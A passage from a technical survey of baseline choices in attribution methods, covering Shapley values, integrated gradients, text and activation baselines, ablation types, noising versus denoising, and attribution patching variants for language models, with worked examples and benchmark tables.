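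Frye and colleagues report a more direct failure of the interventional version. They generated rows of 20 features that normally agree with one another, apart from some noise. In the 1% of rows that were outliers, the first five features took the opposite value. They trained a detector that found the outliers with 100% accuracy, and counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features had the five highest scores. The interventional version was wrong for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while the conditional version was wrong far less often. The interventional version went wrong because splicing rows together creates new outliers, which the detector also flags. The scores therefore describe the detector's behaviour correctly, but they do not help someone who wants to know what is odd about a particular row.

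The conditional version is hard to use in practice because nobody knows the conditional distribution. If the features are continuous, there may be no other training row that matches the input on even one of them. Sundararajan and Najmi show that using the raw training data anyway then gives every feature the same score, whatever the model computes, because the first feature added in each ordering narrows the data to the input itself and gets all the credit. Users therefore have to smooth the data or model the distribution, and the scores depend on how they do it. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large pretrained models for tables to make the estimates.

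Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting interventional scores for tree models by default, and discussing conditional scores when the correlation between features is structural, such as when one column is a function of another.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position, which is to intervene on the real attributes and follow the effects through a causal diagram. In the example with two equal features, the scores are (0.5, 0.5) if $x_2$ causes $x_1$, because changing $x_2$ would then change the output. They are (1, 0) if $x_1$ causes $x_2$ or if both have a common cause. This method suits a loan applicant who wants to know what would happen if they earned more, but few users have the causal diagram it requires.

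### The comparison group as a question

The interventional version still leaves open which rows to use as background. Merrick and Taly prove that its scores are an average of single-baseline scores:

$$\phi(v_{x,D}) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim D}\left[\phi(v_{x,r})\right]$$

In the example, the input (1, 1) gets scores of (0, 0) against the row (1, 1) and (2, 0) against the row (−1, −1), which average to (1, 0). Each comparison answers a contrastive question, "why this output and not that one?", so the choice of background rows determines the question. If a student asks why a grading program gave an essay a B+, Merrick and Taly suggest comparing it with the essays that got an A−, not with every essay. The conditional version does not work this way, because its comparison group changes with each subset of known features.

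In their main case, a model of Lending Club loans gives a high-income borrower a 0.28 chance of default, and the lender rejects the application. Merrick and Taly compared the borrower first with all applicants and then only with those the model would accept:

| Comparison group | Average prediction | New accounts | Address | Credit score | Income | Debt-to-income ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
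| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Recently opened accounts matter most in both rows. The borrower's credit score, income and debts seem irrelevant in the comparison with all applicants, but account for about a third of the gap in the comparison with accepted applicants. The second comparison is more useful to someone who wants to know why they were turned down. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing a baseline that also matches the applicant on whatever they cannot change, such as age. Those features then score 0, so the whole gap is attributed to features the applicant could change.

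An average over a broad group can also hide large effects that cancel out. In a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an average score of only 3 for a prediction of 210. But in more than 60% of the individual comparisons it had the largest score of any feature, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Merrick and Taly therefore advise users to check the spread of the scores before relying on the mean.

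Small background samples add noise. With 100 random reference rows, the 95% confidence interval for the hour's average score ran from −36 to 15, compared with 0 to 5 for the full test set. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that a new background sample also changes the quantity SHAP estimates, so repeated runs can explain the same prediction differently. *RelShap* (2026) cites evidence that skewed or manipulated background data can substantially distort SHAP scores, and that a selectively chosen sample can hide a model's reliance on a feature.

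### Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients

With a single baseline, a user can choose between Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients. If there are two features, the possible inputs between the baseline and the actual input form a rectangle. Baseline Shapley switches one feature at a time, so it follows the edges of the rectangle and averages over the two routes, while integrated gradients changes both features together along the diagonal. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if each feature is divided into many small steps and Shapley values are computed for the steps, the routes cluster around the diagonal and, for a smooth function, the result approaches integrated gradients.

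Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, prove that the two methods agree on differentiable additive models, where each feature contributes separately, and on plain products such as $x_1 x_2 x_3$. They also agree on sums of such terms. They can differ on other interactions:

| Function | Input | Baseline Shapley | Integrated gradients |
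|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 x_2$ | (1, 1) | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| $x_1 x_2^2$ | (1, 1) | ½, ½ | ⅓, ⅔ |
| $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ | (5, 1) | 170, 46 | 180, 36 |

All three rows use a baseline of (0, 0). In the last row, integrated gradients divides the total of 216 in the ratio 5 to 1, the same ratio as the inputs. With a zero baseline, it divides the total in proportion to the inputs for any function of their sum. Baseline Shapley instead guarantees that raising a feature never lowers its score if the function never falls as that feature rises. Sundararajan and Najmi find the result of integrated gradients "a bit more principled" for the cubed sum. They also note that Baseline Shapley is likely to create less realistic inputs. On a photograph with a black baseline, it mixes black pixels with real ones, whereas integrated gradients uses darker copies of the whole picture.

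Feng and colleagues also fitted neural networks to simulated data and found that the gaps between the two methods were not very large. They recommend Baseline Shapley for tabular data because it works on more kinds of model. A decision tree's output, for example, changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient to integrate.

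## Baselines for text

A black image is a valid input to an image model, but text has no equivalent because no word means "there is no word here". A text baseline must put something at each position, and every candidate either has its own meaning or is an input that most models were not trained on.

A language model's embedding table has one row per token, so a real prompt contains only vectors from that table. A photograph at half brightness still looks like a photograph, but the midpoint between the embeddings of "Paris" and "dog" usually matches no token. Integrated gradients runs the model on such in-between points, moving every word's embedding at once along a straight line from the baseline to the input. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) tried to reduce this problem by using a path that stays close to real words. But Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues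 (2025), in *Noiser*, point out that even swapping one real token for another can produce text unlike the training data.

### Ways to fill a position

| Baseline | What replaces the word | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | It is not the embedding of any word |
| Padding | The token that fills out short texts in a batch | Models normally ignore it, so its meaning is unclear |
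| Mask | The token that marks a hidden word | Only some models have one |
| Mean | The average of all embeddings | It is not a word either |
| Deletion | Nothing | Later words move up, and the grammar may break |
| Another word | A plausible alternative | The score depends on the alternative |

The zero vector is the traditional baseline for text. *DBR* (2025) uses it to find "shortcut" words that a text classifier relies on too heavily. However, gradients can be unstable near zero. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) trains models to predict each token from the ones before it while blanking out some of the input. Blanking with a zero vector often made the gradients infinite, while using the mean embedding kept training stable. This result concerns training rather than attribution, but integrated gradients with a zero baseline also depends on gradients near zero.

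*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compared mask and padding tokens as baselines, using the older rule that the target should be near zero at the baseline. With a single token, the model's output was about 1.4 for both. With 25 tokens it was 0.05 for masks and 0.80 for padding, and with 100 tokens it was 0.07 and 1.12. The paper recommends the mask token, which is trained to stand in for any missing word.

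Deleting a word avoids the need for a replacement vector, but it turns "The Colosseum is in" into "The is in". It also provides no path from a missing word to a present one, which integrated gradients requires. Replacing "Colosseum" with "Louvre", as in the earlier patching example, keeps the sentence normal and makes the comparison clear. This works well when a word has an obvious alternative, but a word like "the" has none. Integrated gradients can be run between the two sentences, but the points between them don't correspond to real text.

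In a chat model, the prompt also contains template tokens that mark who is speaking. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) keeps these tokens in the baseline and replaces only the user's text with padding and the user's picture with a black image. The baseline is therefore an empty message in a normal conversation.

Sometimes the baseline is a software default. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) used the default baseline for integrated gradients in Captum, a popular attribution library. For a related method, it replaced every token's ID number with 0. The model then looks up the token with that ID, which is the exclamation mark in GPT-2's vocabulary, rather than receiving a zero vector.

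### Sequential integrated gradients

Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that moving all the words at once can create sentences with no clear meaning, or with a very different meaning from the original. His method changes one word at a time. The baseline for word $i$ is the original sentence with only that word replaced by the mask token. If $x^{(i)}$ is this sentence and $m$ is the mask embedding, the score is

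$$\mathrm{SIG}_i(x) = (x_i - m)^{\top} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x^{(i)} + \alpha (x - x^{(i)})\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Only word $i$ moves along this path, so completeness gives it the whole change in the target:

$$\mathrm{SIG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x^{(i)})$$

With enough steps, the score is therefore just the drop in the target when the model sees a mask in place of the word. Two ordinary runs of the model would give the same number without any gradients. (The equality holds when the user adds up the components of the word's attribution vector, as the formula does.)

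When the baseline masks only the word being scored, the words' scores don't add up to a fixed total. Suppose a review calls a film "awful" and "terrible", and either word is enough for a classifier to call the review negative. Masking one word changes little because the other remains, so both score near zero. Ordinary integrated gradients from a fully masked review would divide the whole change in the classifier's output among the words.

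### Four baselines on RoBERTa

*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) compared four of these baselines on BERTAgent, a model that scores how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. BERTAgent is built on RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in masked words. The test texts were about 4,700 tweets and sentences from film reviews and personal stories. Each baseline kept the tokens that mark the start and end of a text, so those tokens received zero attribution, and replaced every other token with a zero vector, a mask token, a padding token or the mean embedding.

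They removed the highest-scoring words and measured how much the output changed, then repeated the test keeping only those words. The baseline made little difference to either result. The mask baseline was consistently the worst by a small but statistically significant margin, and the other three were about equal.

The mask did best on a different measure, the gap between the sum of the scores and the total that completeness requires. Zero was close behind, and padding and the mean did worst. But this measure only checks whether the scores add up correctly. Aghababaei and colleagues chose the zero baseline, partly because the model's output at that baseline was closest to zero for most text lengths. Their choice differs from the earlier advice to use masks, but that advice came from comparing masks only with padding.

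Aghababaei and colleagues also tested sequential integrated gradients. It beat ordinary integrated gradients only on the removal test, and only for texts of up to about ten tokens. It took 4.7 seconds per short text, compared with 0.45 seconds for the ordinary version. They used a zero vector as the baseline, so their results don't show how well Enguehard's version, which uses a mask, would have done.

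On left-to-right models, Ghasemi Madani and colleagues found that the ranking depended on the task. They tested six models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, and randomly hid parts of each token's embedding according to its score. The table shows average faithfulness, where 0 matches random scores and higher is better:

| Method | Completing facts | Linking distant words | Writing biographies |
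|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | 0.26 | 1.36 | 2.55 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Removing one token at a time | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 |

The middle column is less reliable than the others. For eight of the ten methods in the full comparison, the published scores for two Gemma models of different sizes are identical to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error. The gap between the second and fourth rows probably comes from implementation details, such as the replacement vector or the number of steps, because the two methods would give the same scores if they used the same replacement and added up the components exactly.

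### A trained state of absence

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) argues that the solution is to train the model on its own baseline. Its diffusion language model, Steerling-8B, learns to reconstruct text in which some tokens have been replaced with a mask token. The share of tokens replaced is drawn at random for each block of text and ranges from none to all. The mask token thus becomes a learned representation of "no information at this position", and the paper uses it as the baseline for integrated gradients.

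They argue that a faithful attribution must both predict what happens when someone changes the input and use a model that was trained on inputs changed in that way. In their view, zero vectors, padding and random tokens fail the second condition in ordinary left-to-right models, because these models don't learn to treat them as missing information from next-token training. The change in output then partly reflects how the model handles unfamiliar inputs.

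The RoBERTa study shows that having a trained mask token is not enough to make the mask a good baseline, since the mask did worst there. But the study does not test the stronger claim about diffusion models. RoBERTa's training hid only a small share of the tokens in each text, so a sentence made up entirely of masks was still unlike its training data. A diffusion model also trains on heavily masked text.

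Madsen and colleagues' training objective covers only the two ends of the path from mask to word, although they write that the path runs through states the model was trained on. During training, each position holds either a mask or a whole token, never a vector 40% of the way between them. Their basic definition of input attribution avoids this problem because it compares the output with and without a mask at one position. Sequential integrated gradients estimates the same quantity. To measure how words jointly affect the output, a user could compute Baseline Shapley values from prompts with different sets of words masked, which would also avoid half-masked tokens but require many more runs.

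Left-to-right models could also be given a trained baseline. Madsen and colleagues cite earlier work that added masking during fine-tuning, though they expect weaker guarantees from it than from masking throughout pretraining. The token-dropout method described above, though designed to get more out of limited training data, also exposes a left-to-right model to a fixed "blank" vector. That vector might be a better baseline for such a model than zero.

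### Why early tokens get too much credit

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) shows how integrated gradients can go wrong without a trained baseline. The paper is mainly about new attribution targets, but an appendix applies integrated gradients with a zero baseline to LLaMA-3.2 1B, a small left-to-right model. In one prompt, the model predicts that a person is "liberal". The plain gradient of that word's logit points mainly to "Columbia" earlier in the text, while integrated gradients gives most of the credit to the first few tokens.

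To find the cause, Liu and colleagues plotted the gradients at different points on the path. At $\alpha \approx 0.01$, where every embedding is almost zero, the gradients were large at the start of the prompt and shrank roughly exponentially with position. They blame attention sinks, which are attention heads' tendency to weight the first tokens heavily regardless of their content. The gradients near $\alpha = 0$ were so large that they dominated the integral. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often had the highest scores.

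This is a single example, but the same paper also has a larger test with 1,000 passages per task. The researchers replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct word. The figures below summarise the drop, so higher is better:

| Model and task | Replacement | Integrated gradients | Gradient times input | Gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
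| LLaMA-3.2 3B, last word of a story | Zero | 0.69 | 1.12 | 1.16 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, last word of a story | Padding | 0.77 | 1.32 | 1.35 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, last word of a story | Zero | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.34 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, last word of a story | Padding | 1.80 | 1.81 | 1.73 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | Zero | 1.34 | 1.17 | 1.06 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | Padding | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

Integrated gradients did much worse than the simpler methods on LLaMA-3.2 3B and about as well as they did on Qwen. It was clearly better only on translation with Gemma-3 4B, and that advantage disappeared when padding replaced the removed tokens. Integrating from zero therefore rarely justified about 20 times the computation.

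### Evidence that integrated gradients still helps

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *GRAINS* (2025). They used integrated gradients to choose tokens for steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. For each of 50 examples, they found the three tokens that most favoured a good answer over a bad one and the three that most favoured the bad one. They replaced each group with the baseline, recorded how the activations changed, and combined the changes into a steering direction. Steering with this direction raised Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on tests of truthfulness, toxicity and faithfulness to a given text from 50.1% to 59.8%. Choosing tokens by SmoothGrad gave 58.2%, by plain gradients 55.4%, and at random 52.8%.

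Several differences could explain why the two papers disagree:

- **The target.** Liu and colleagues explained one token's logit, while Nguyen and colleagues explained the log-probability of a good answer minus that of a bad one. If the first tokens affect both answers equally, their influence cancels out.
- **The steps.** Nguyen and colleagues used only five steps, at $\alpha = 0.2, 0.4, \ldots, 1$, and so skipped the region near zero where Liu and colleagues saw the worst distortion. The tests on LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma started at 0.05.
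- **The scoring rule.** Nguyen and colleagues added up the components of each token's attribution vector, so positive and negative parts could cancel. Liu and colleagues took the vector's length. A vector of (3, −3) scores 0 under the first rule and about 4.2 under the second. This cannot be the whole explanation, because gradient times input used the length as well and often did better.
- **The measure of success.** The steering test pooled 50 examples, which can average out errors on individual prompts, and even random tokens improved accuracy by almost three points. The other test scored every passage separately.

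The studies also compared different methods. Nguyen and colleagues did not include gradient times input, which matched or beat integrated gradients in most of the tests by Liu and colleagues, so the path may contribute little to the improvement Nguyen and colleagues found over plain gradients. They used a zero or mask embedding as the baseline, and they list this choice as one of the factors that can affect their results. Running both scoring rules and both sets of steps on the same prompts, with the same target, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the baseline.

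## Baselines for activations inside the network

An activation inside a network has no natural "off" value, just as text has no blank word. Researchers who overwrite an attention head's activation must therefore choose a replacement value, called the baseline. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways the replacement can make the model's output worse. In deletion, later layers lose information about the prompt that they needed. In spoofing, the new value introduces false information, so later layers treat the prompt as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never arose in training. Li and Janson argue that only deletion measures a component's importance, so a good baseline should cause as little spoofing as possible.

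### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, which removes everything the component wrote, including any part that is the same on every prompt and that later layers depend on. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation in its main experiments. It notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral, and repeats the experiments with mean ablation as a check. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) cuts a model down to the components that one task needs and ablates the rest. With zero ablation, the reduced model needed more components to perform well, probably because zeroing an irrelevant component can disturb later ones that matter. Zero is a more natural value for the latents of a sparse autoencoder or transcoder, since nearly all of them are off at any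 given token.

Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a set of reference prompts, so it removes only the difference between the current activation and that average. The choice of reference prompts matters because an average over prompts for one task keeps whatever they have in common, much of which an average over general text would remove. The average can also be a value the component never takes.

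Resample ablation replaces an activation with the one from another prompt, drawn at random. The new value is always one the model produced on a real prompt, but it carries the details of that prompt. If the other prompt was about Anna, the head may now push the model towards "Anna". As with interventional Shapley values, combining parts of two real cases can also create a combination that never occurs.

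Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced, searches for the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D}}\; \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}_A(X, a),\, \mathcal{M}(X)\big)$$

$\mathcal{M}(X)$ is the model's normal output on a prompt $X$ from the task $\mathcal{D}$, $\mathcal{M}_A(X, a)$ is its output with component $A$ fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the gap between the two outputs. No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

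Two toy components show how the four baselines differ. One takes the value 9 on half of the prompts and 11 on the other half, and the model outputs that value. The other takes the values −1 and 1 equally often, and the model outputs its square, which is always 1. The table gives the average squared change in the output:

| Ablation | Output $a$, where $a$ is 9 or 11 | Output $a^2$, where $a$ is −1 or 1 |
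|---|---|---|
| Zero | 101 | 1 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Resample | 2 | 0 |
| Optimal | 1 | 0 |

In the left column, zero ablation gives a loss of 101, 100 of it from inserting a value far outside the usual range. In the right column, the component's sign makes no difference to the output, but mean ablation still gives a loss of 1 because the average, 0, never occurs. Optimal ablation has the lowest loss in both columns. Li and Janson prove that this always holds among methods whose replacement value does not depend on the prompt. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average loss cannot be lower than that of the best constant.

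They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, using sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The model has to supply the recipient's name. Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. Li and Janson ablated each attention head and MLP in turn and measured how far the model's output moved. They also tried copying activations from a matched prompt, the same sentence with random new names. The middle column shows the loss under optimal ablation as a share of the loss under each method, for the median component:

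| Ablation | Optimal loss as a share of this loss | Rank correlation with matched prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Matched prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

About eight-ninths of the median loss under zero ablation was spoofing, by Li and Janson's definition. Optimal ablation gives the lowest loss by design, so this result alone does not show that it is the right baseline. The rank correlation is better evidence, because the definition of optimal ablation does not guarantee agreement with matched prompts.

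However, optimal ablation can make a necessary component look unimportant. The constant is trained on prompts from a single task, so it can supply any signal that all of those prompts require. If a head's only role is to signal to later layers that a name should come next, replacing its output with the constant would not hurt performance, even if the model could not do the task without that signal. Optimal ablation also takes a lot of compute for groups of components, because the best constant for one component depends on which others are ablated.

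### Gaussian noise on the input

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022 to find where a model stores facts. The method adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of a subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restores clean activations and measures how much of the probability of "Paris" returns. This needs no second prompt, but the noise only blurs the subject, and the noisy embeddings match no real word. The amount of noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda cite Zhang and Nanda's finding that the model can still give the right answer with slightly less noise.

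Li and Janson repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with a trained constant in place of the noise. The correct answer had an average probability of 30.6% on clean prompts, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, while no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% there with noise. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

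The peak is higher partly because Li and Janson trained the constant to maximize recovery. That training doesn't explain the lower figures for the middle layers, which suggest that noise gives small scores to layers that do little.

### Matched prompts

The baseline can also come from the activations on a matched prompt, which differs from the original in a chosen respect. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend matched prompts over zero and mean ablation because they allow more precise comparisons and tend to keep activations closer to normal. However, patching has no effect on a component whose activation is the same in both prompts, so a matched prompt hides whatever the two prompts share, just as integrated gradients gives no credit to a pixel that equals its baseline.

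Consider the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which calls for "Mary". A model can complete it by keeping track of the two names, noticing which one is repeated, and copying the other to the output. Two altered versions reveal different parts of this computation:

| Altered sentence | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| When John and Mary went to the store, **Mary** gave a drink to | Which name is repeated, and so the answer | The names and their order in the first clause |
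| When **Tom** and **Anna** went to the store, **Tom** gave a drink to | All the names | The pattern, in which the first name is repeated and the second is the answer |

Exchanging the names' roles can reveal a head that detects which name is repeated, but not one that only records that the second name is Mary. Using new names can reveal the head that records "Mary", but not one that only detects that the first of the two names is repeated. Either change can reveal a head that copies the answer to the output, but neither can reveal what makes the model predict a person's name at all.

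A third version, with "Alice and Bob" in the first clause and "Charlie" in the second, changes the names and breaks the pattern of repetition. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest changing all the names in this way to find and confirm every relevant component. They generally advise small changes for exploring a model and broad ones for checking a finished explanation.

A well-matched prompt is not always available. The two prompts usually need to have the same tokens at all but a few positions, and someone has to work out which difference matters. Li and Janson warn that this may be impossible for more general behaviours. They also note that replacing an activation with one from a matched prompt removes only part of the information, because the replacement still reflects everything the prompts have in common.

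### Noising and denoising

Researchers can swap activations between a clean prompt and a matched corrupted prompt in either direction. In noising, they run the model on the clean prompt and replace an activation with the one from the corrupted prompt. If the behaviour breaks, the clean activation was necessary to maintain it. In denoising, they run the model on the corrupted prompt and insert an activation from the clean one. If the behaviour returns, that activation was sufficient to restore it.

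Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give very different results. They illustrate this with a simple circuit, meaning a set of components that together produce a behaviour. Component C controls the output and reads from A and B, both of which are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one:

| Circuit | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | 0 AND 1 = 0, so the behaviour breaks | 1 AND 0 = 0, so nothing comes back |
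| C = A OR B | 0 OR 1 = 1, so the behaviour survives | 1 OR 0 = 1, so the behaviour comes back |

The same holds for B. If researchers patch one component at a time, noising finds all three components of the AND circuit but only C in the OR circuit. Denoising finds all three in the OR circuit but only C in the AND circuit.

Real models contain both AND and OR structures. A head that depends on the output of an earlier head behaves like an AND circuit. Backup heads, which take over when another head fails, behave like an OR circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so noising the main head would show only about 30% of its effect.

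"Sufficient" also has a limited meaning here. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Noising finds the neuron, the head and the embeddings of both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean activation already includes the head's output. The neuron is therefore sufficient only if everything before it ran on the clean prompt.

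### Errors in attribution patching

Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching activations, can fail even with a well-chosen baseline. One cause is saturation, where the target is flat around the clean activation, so the estimate is close to zero. The extreme case is when the target is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the output distribution has moved from the original. KL divergence is at its minimum on the unpatched run, so its gradient there is zero and every component scores zero.

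Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address this by borrowing the path from integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, scores the connections between components, called edges. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, $z$ and $z'$ are the embeddings of the two prompts, and $z_v$ is the input to $v$. The loss $L$ is the negative of the performance measure. Hanna and colleagues use $m = 5$ steps.

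"Have Faith in Faithfulness" tested EAP-IG on six tasks with GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges. For each task, it built circuits from high-scoring edges, patched all the other edges from the corrupted prompt, and measured the share of the model's performance that remained. On subject–verb agreement, circuits from plain attribution patching failed completely until they had 1,000 edges. On a task that asks for the country of a capital city, EAP-IG beat plain attribution patching by at least 0.2 at every circuit size. But on IOI, with a logit difference as the target, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits from actual activation patching quickly passed 0.8.

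Kramár and colleagues identified cancellation as another cause of missed components. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is −9.99, an error of 11%, the estimated total is 0.01, a hundredth of the true value.

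Their remedy, GradDrop, recomputes the estimate with one backward pass per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values. In the example, if the indirect effect runs through a single later layer, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10. In a 12-layer model the average would be about 0.9, enough to get the component noticed.

Kramár and colleagues highlight three missed components that GradDrop recovered. In two, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as expected if indirect effects cancelled much of it. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have occurred between indirect routes. Their full method, AtP\*, combines GradDrop with the exact recomputation of attention weights described earlier.

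*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the target's value backwards through the network by rules designed to preserve the total. One rule covers the SiLU function, $x\,\sigma(x)$, which many MLPs use and in which $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At $x \approx -1.28$ the gradient of SiLU is 0, although its output is about −0.28. RelP treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant, which gives a slope of about 0.22, the slope of a straight line from the origin to the current point. RelP therefore combines two baselines. The matched prompt sets the change in activation, and an implicit zero sets the slope.

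RelP takes no more compute than attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both with real patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts, where the two people swap roles between the prompts in each pair. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested RelP on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. RelP with one backward pass beat integrated gradients with ten passes in almost all settings, and about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly. They also tested a zero baseline, because for many behaviours researchers may not know how to write a matched prompt.

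### A benchmark comparison from 2026

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) compares these methods on 12 combinations of model and task, with models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Each method ranks the model's heads and MLPs. The test keeps the top-ranked ones, patches the rest with activations from a matched prompt, and measures how much of the right answer's lead over the wrong one remains, averaged over circuit sizes. A random ranking scores about 0.25. Scores can exceed 1 because removing components that work against the right answer increases its lead.

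| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Denoising one component at a time | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.46 |
| RelP | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 |
| Noising one component at a time | 1.15 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 |

Denoising did hardly better than chance. This would be expected if the circuits behave mostly like AND circuits, since restoring one component does little while the others still run on the corrupted prompt. Noising did much better but still fell short of integrated gradients with ten steps, even though the gradient methods try to approximate real patching. Single patches miss how components work together, so a method can approximate them less exactly and still find a better circuit.

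The number of steps mattered more for some models than for others. On IOI, going from five steps to ten raised the score from 1.29 to 1.54 for GPT-2 small, but from 0.25 to 1.37 for Qwen2.5 0.5B. So the five steps that Hanna and colleagues chose for GPT-2 small are not a safe default for other models.

RelP's low score conflicts with the statement by Arora, Wu and colleagues that it performs best on this benchmark. One likely cause is that RelP treats attention weights as constants, so it misses components that act by changing where the model attends. A variant that propagates the gradient through the attention weights scored 0.85, and AttnLRP, a related method that splits the credit between the attention weights and the content they move, scored 1.32. RelP may still be a good choice for single neurons, which this ranking does not cover.

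AtP\* did not improve on plain attribution patching here. On the eight tasks with results for both, AtP\* and Kramár and colleagues' version of plain attribution patching each averaged 0.87. That version ignores the sign of each estimate, which may be why its average differs from the 0.46 in the table. AtP\*'s correction for attention weights probably could not help, because the benchmark ranks only whole heads, while the correction applies to a head's queries and keys, the vectors that determine where the head attends.

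Matryoshka Attribution learns its ranking by gradient descent. At each training step, it picks a random circuit size, mixes matched-prompt activations into the lower-ranked components, and adjusts the scores to increase the right answer's lead. Some of its advantage comes from training on almost the same quantity that the test measures. A second measure checks only whether the right answer stays ahead, and gives more weight to small circuits. On that measure, Matryoshka Attribution averaged 0.48, and integrated gradients with ten steps averaged 0.47.

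## Logits, probabilities and losses as targets

For a language model's next-token prediction, the usual targets are the token's logit, its probability, its log-probability and the cross-entropy loss from training. All four measure how strongly the model favours the token, but all except the logit also depend on the logits of the other tokens in the vocabulary. An attribution method can therefore rank the same inputs differently depending on the target.

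### Four gradients

Let $z_1, \ldots, z_n$ be the logits, $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ their softmax probabilities, and $c$ the token to explain. The gradient of the logit is simply $\nabla z_c$. For the probability, the first step is to differentiate the softmax:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_i} = p_c(\delta_{ic} - p_i)$$

where $\delta_{ic}$ is 1 if $i = c$ and 0 otherwise. Raising a token's own logit raises its probability, and raising any other logit lowers it. The chain rule then gives

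$$\nabla p_c = p_c\Big(\nabla z_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k\Big)$$

The log-probability is $\log p_c = z_c - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and its gradient lacks the factor in front:

$$\nabla \log p_c = \nabla z_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k$$

The gradient of $\log p_c$ is the chosen logit's gradient minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. When $c$ is the correct token, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_c$, so its gradient is the same with the sign reversed.

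The average includes $c$ itself. Taking that term out gives

$$\nabla \log p_c = (1 - p_c)\Big(\nabla z_c - \sum_{k \neq c} \frac{p_k}{1 - p_c} \nabla z_k\Big)$$

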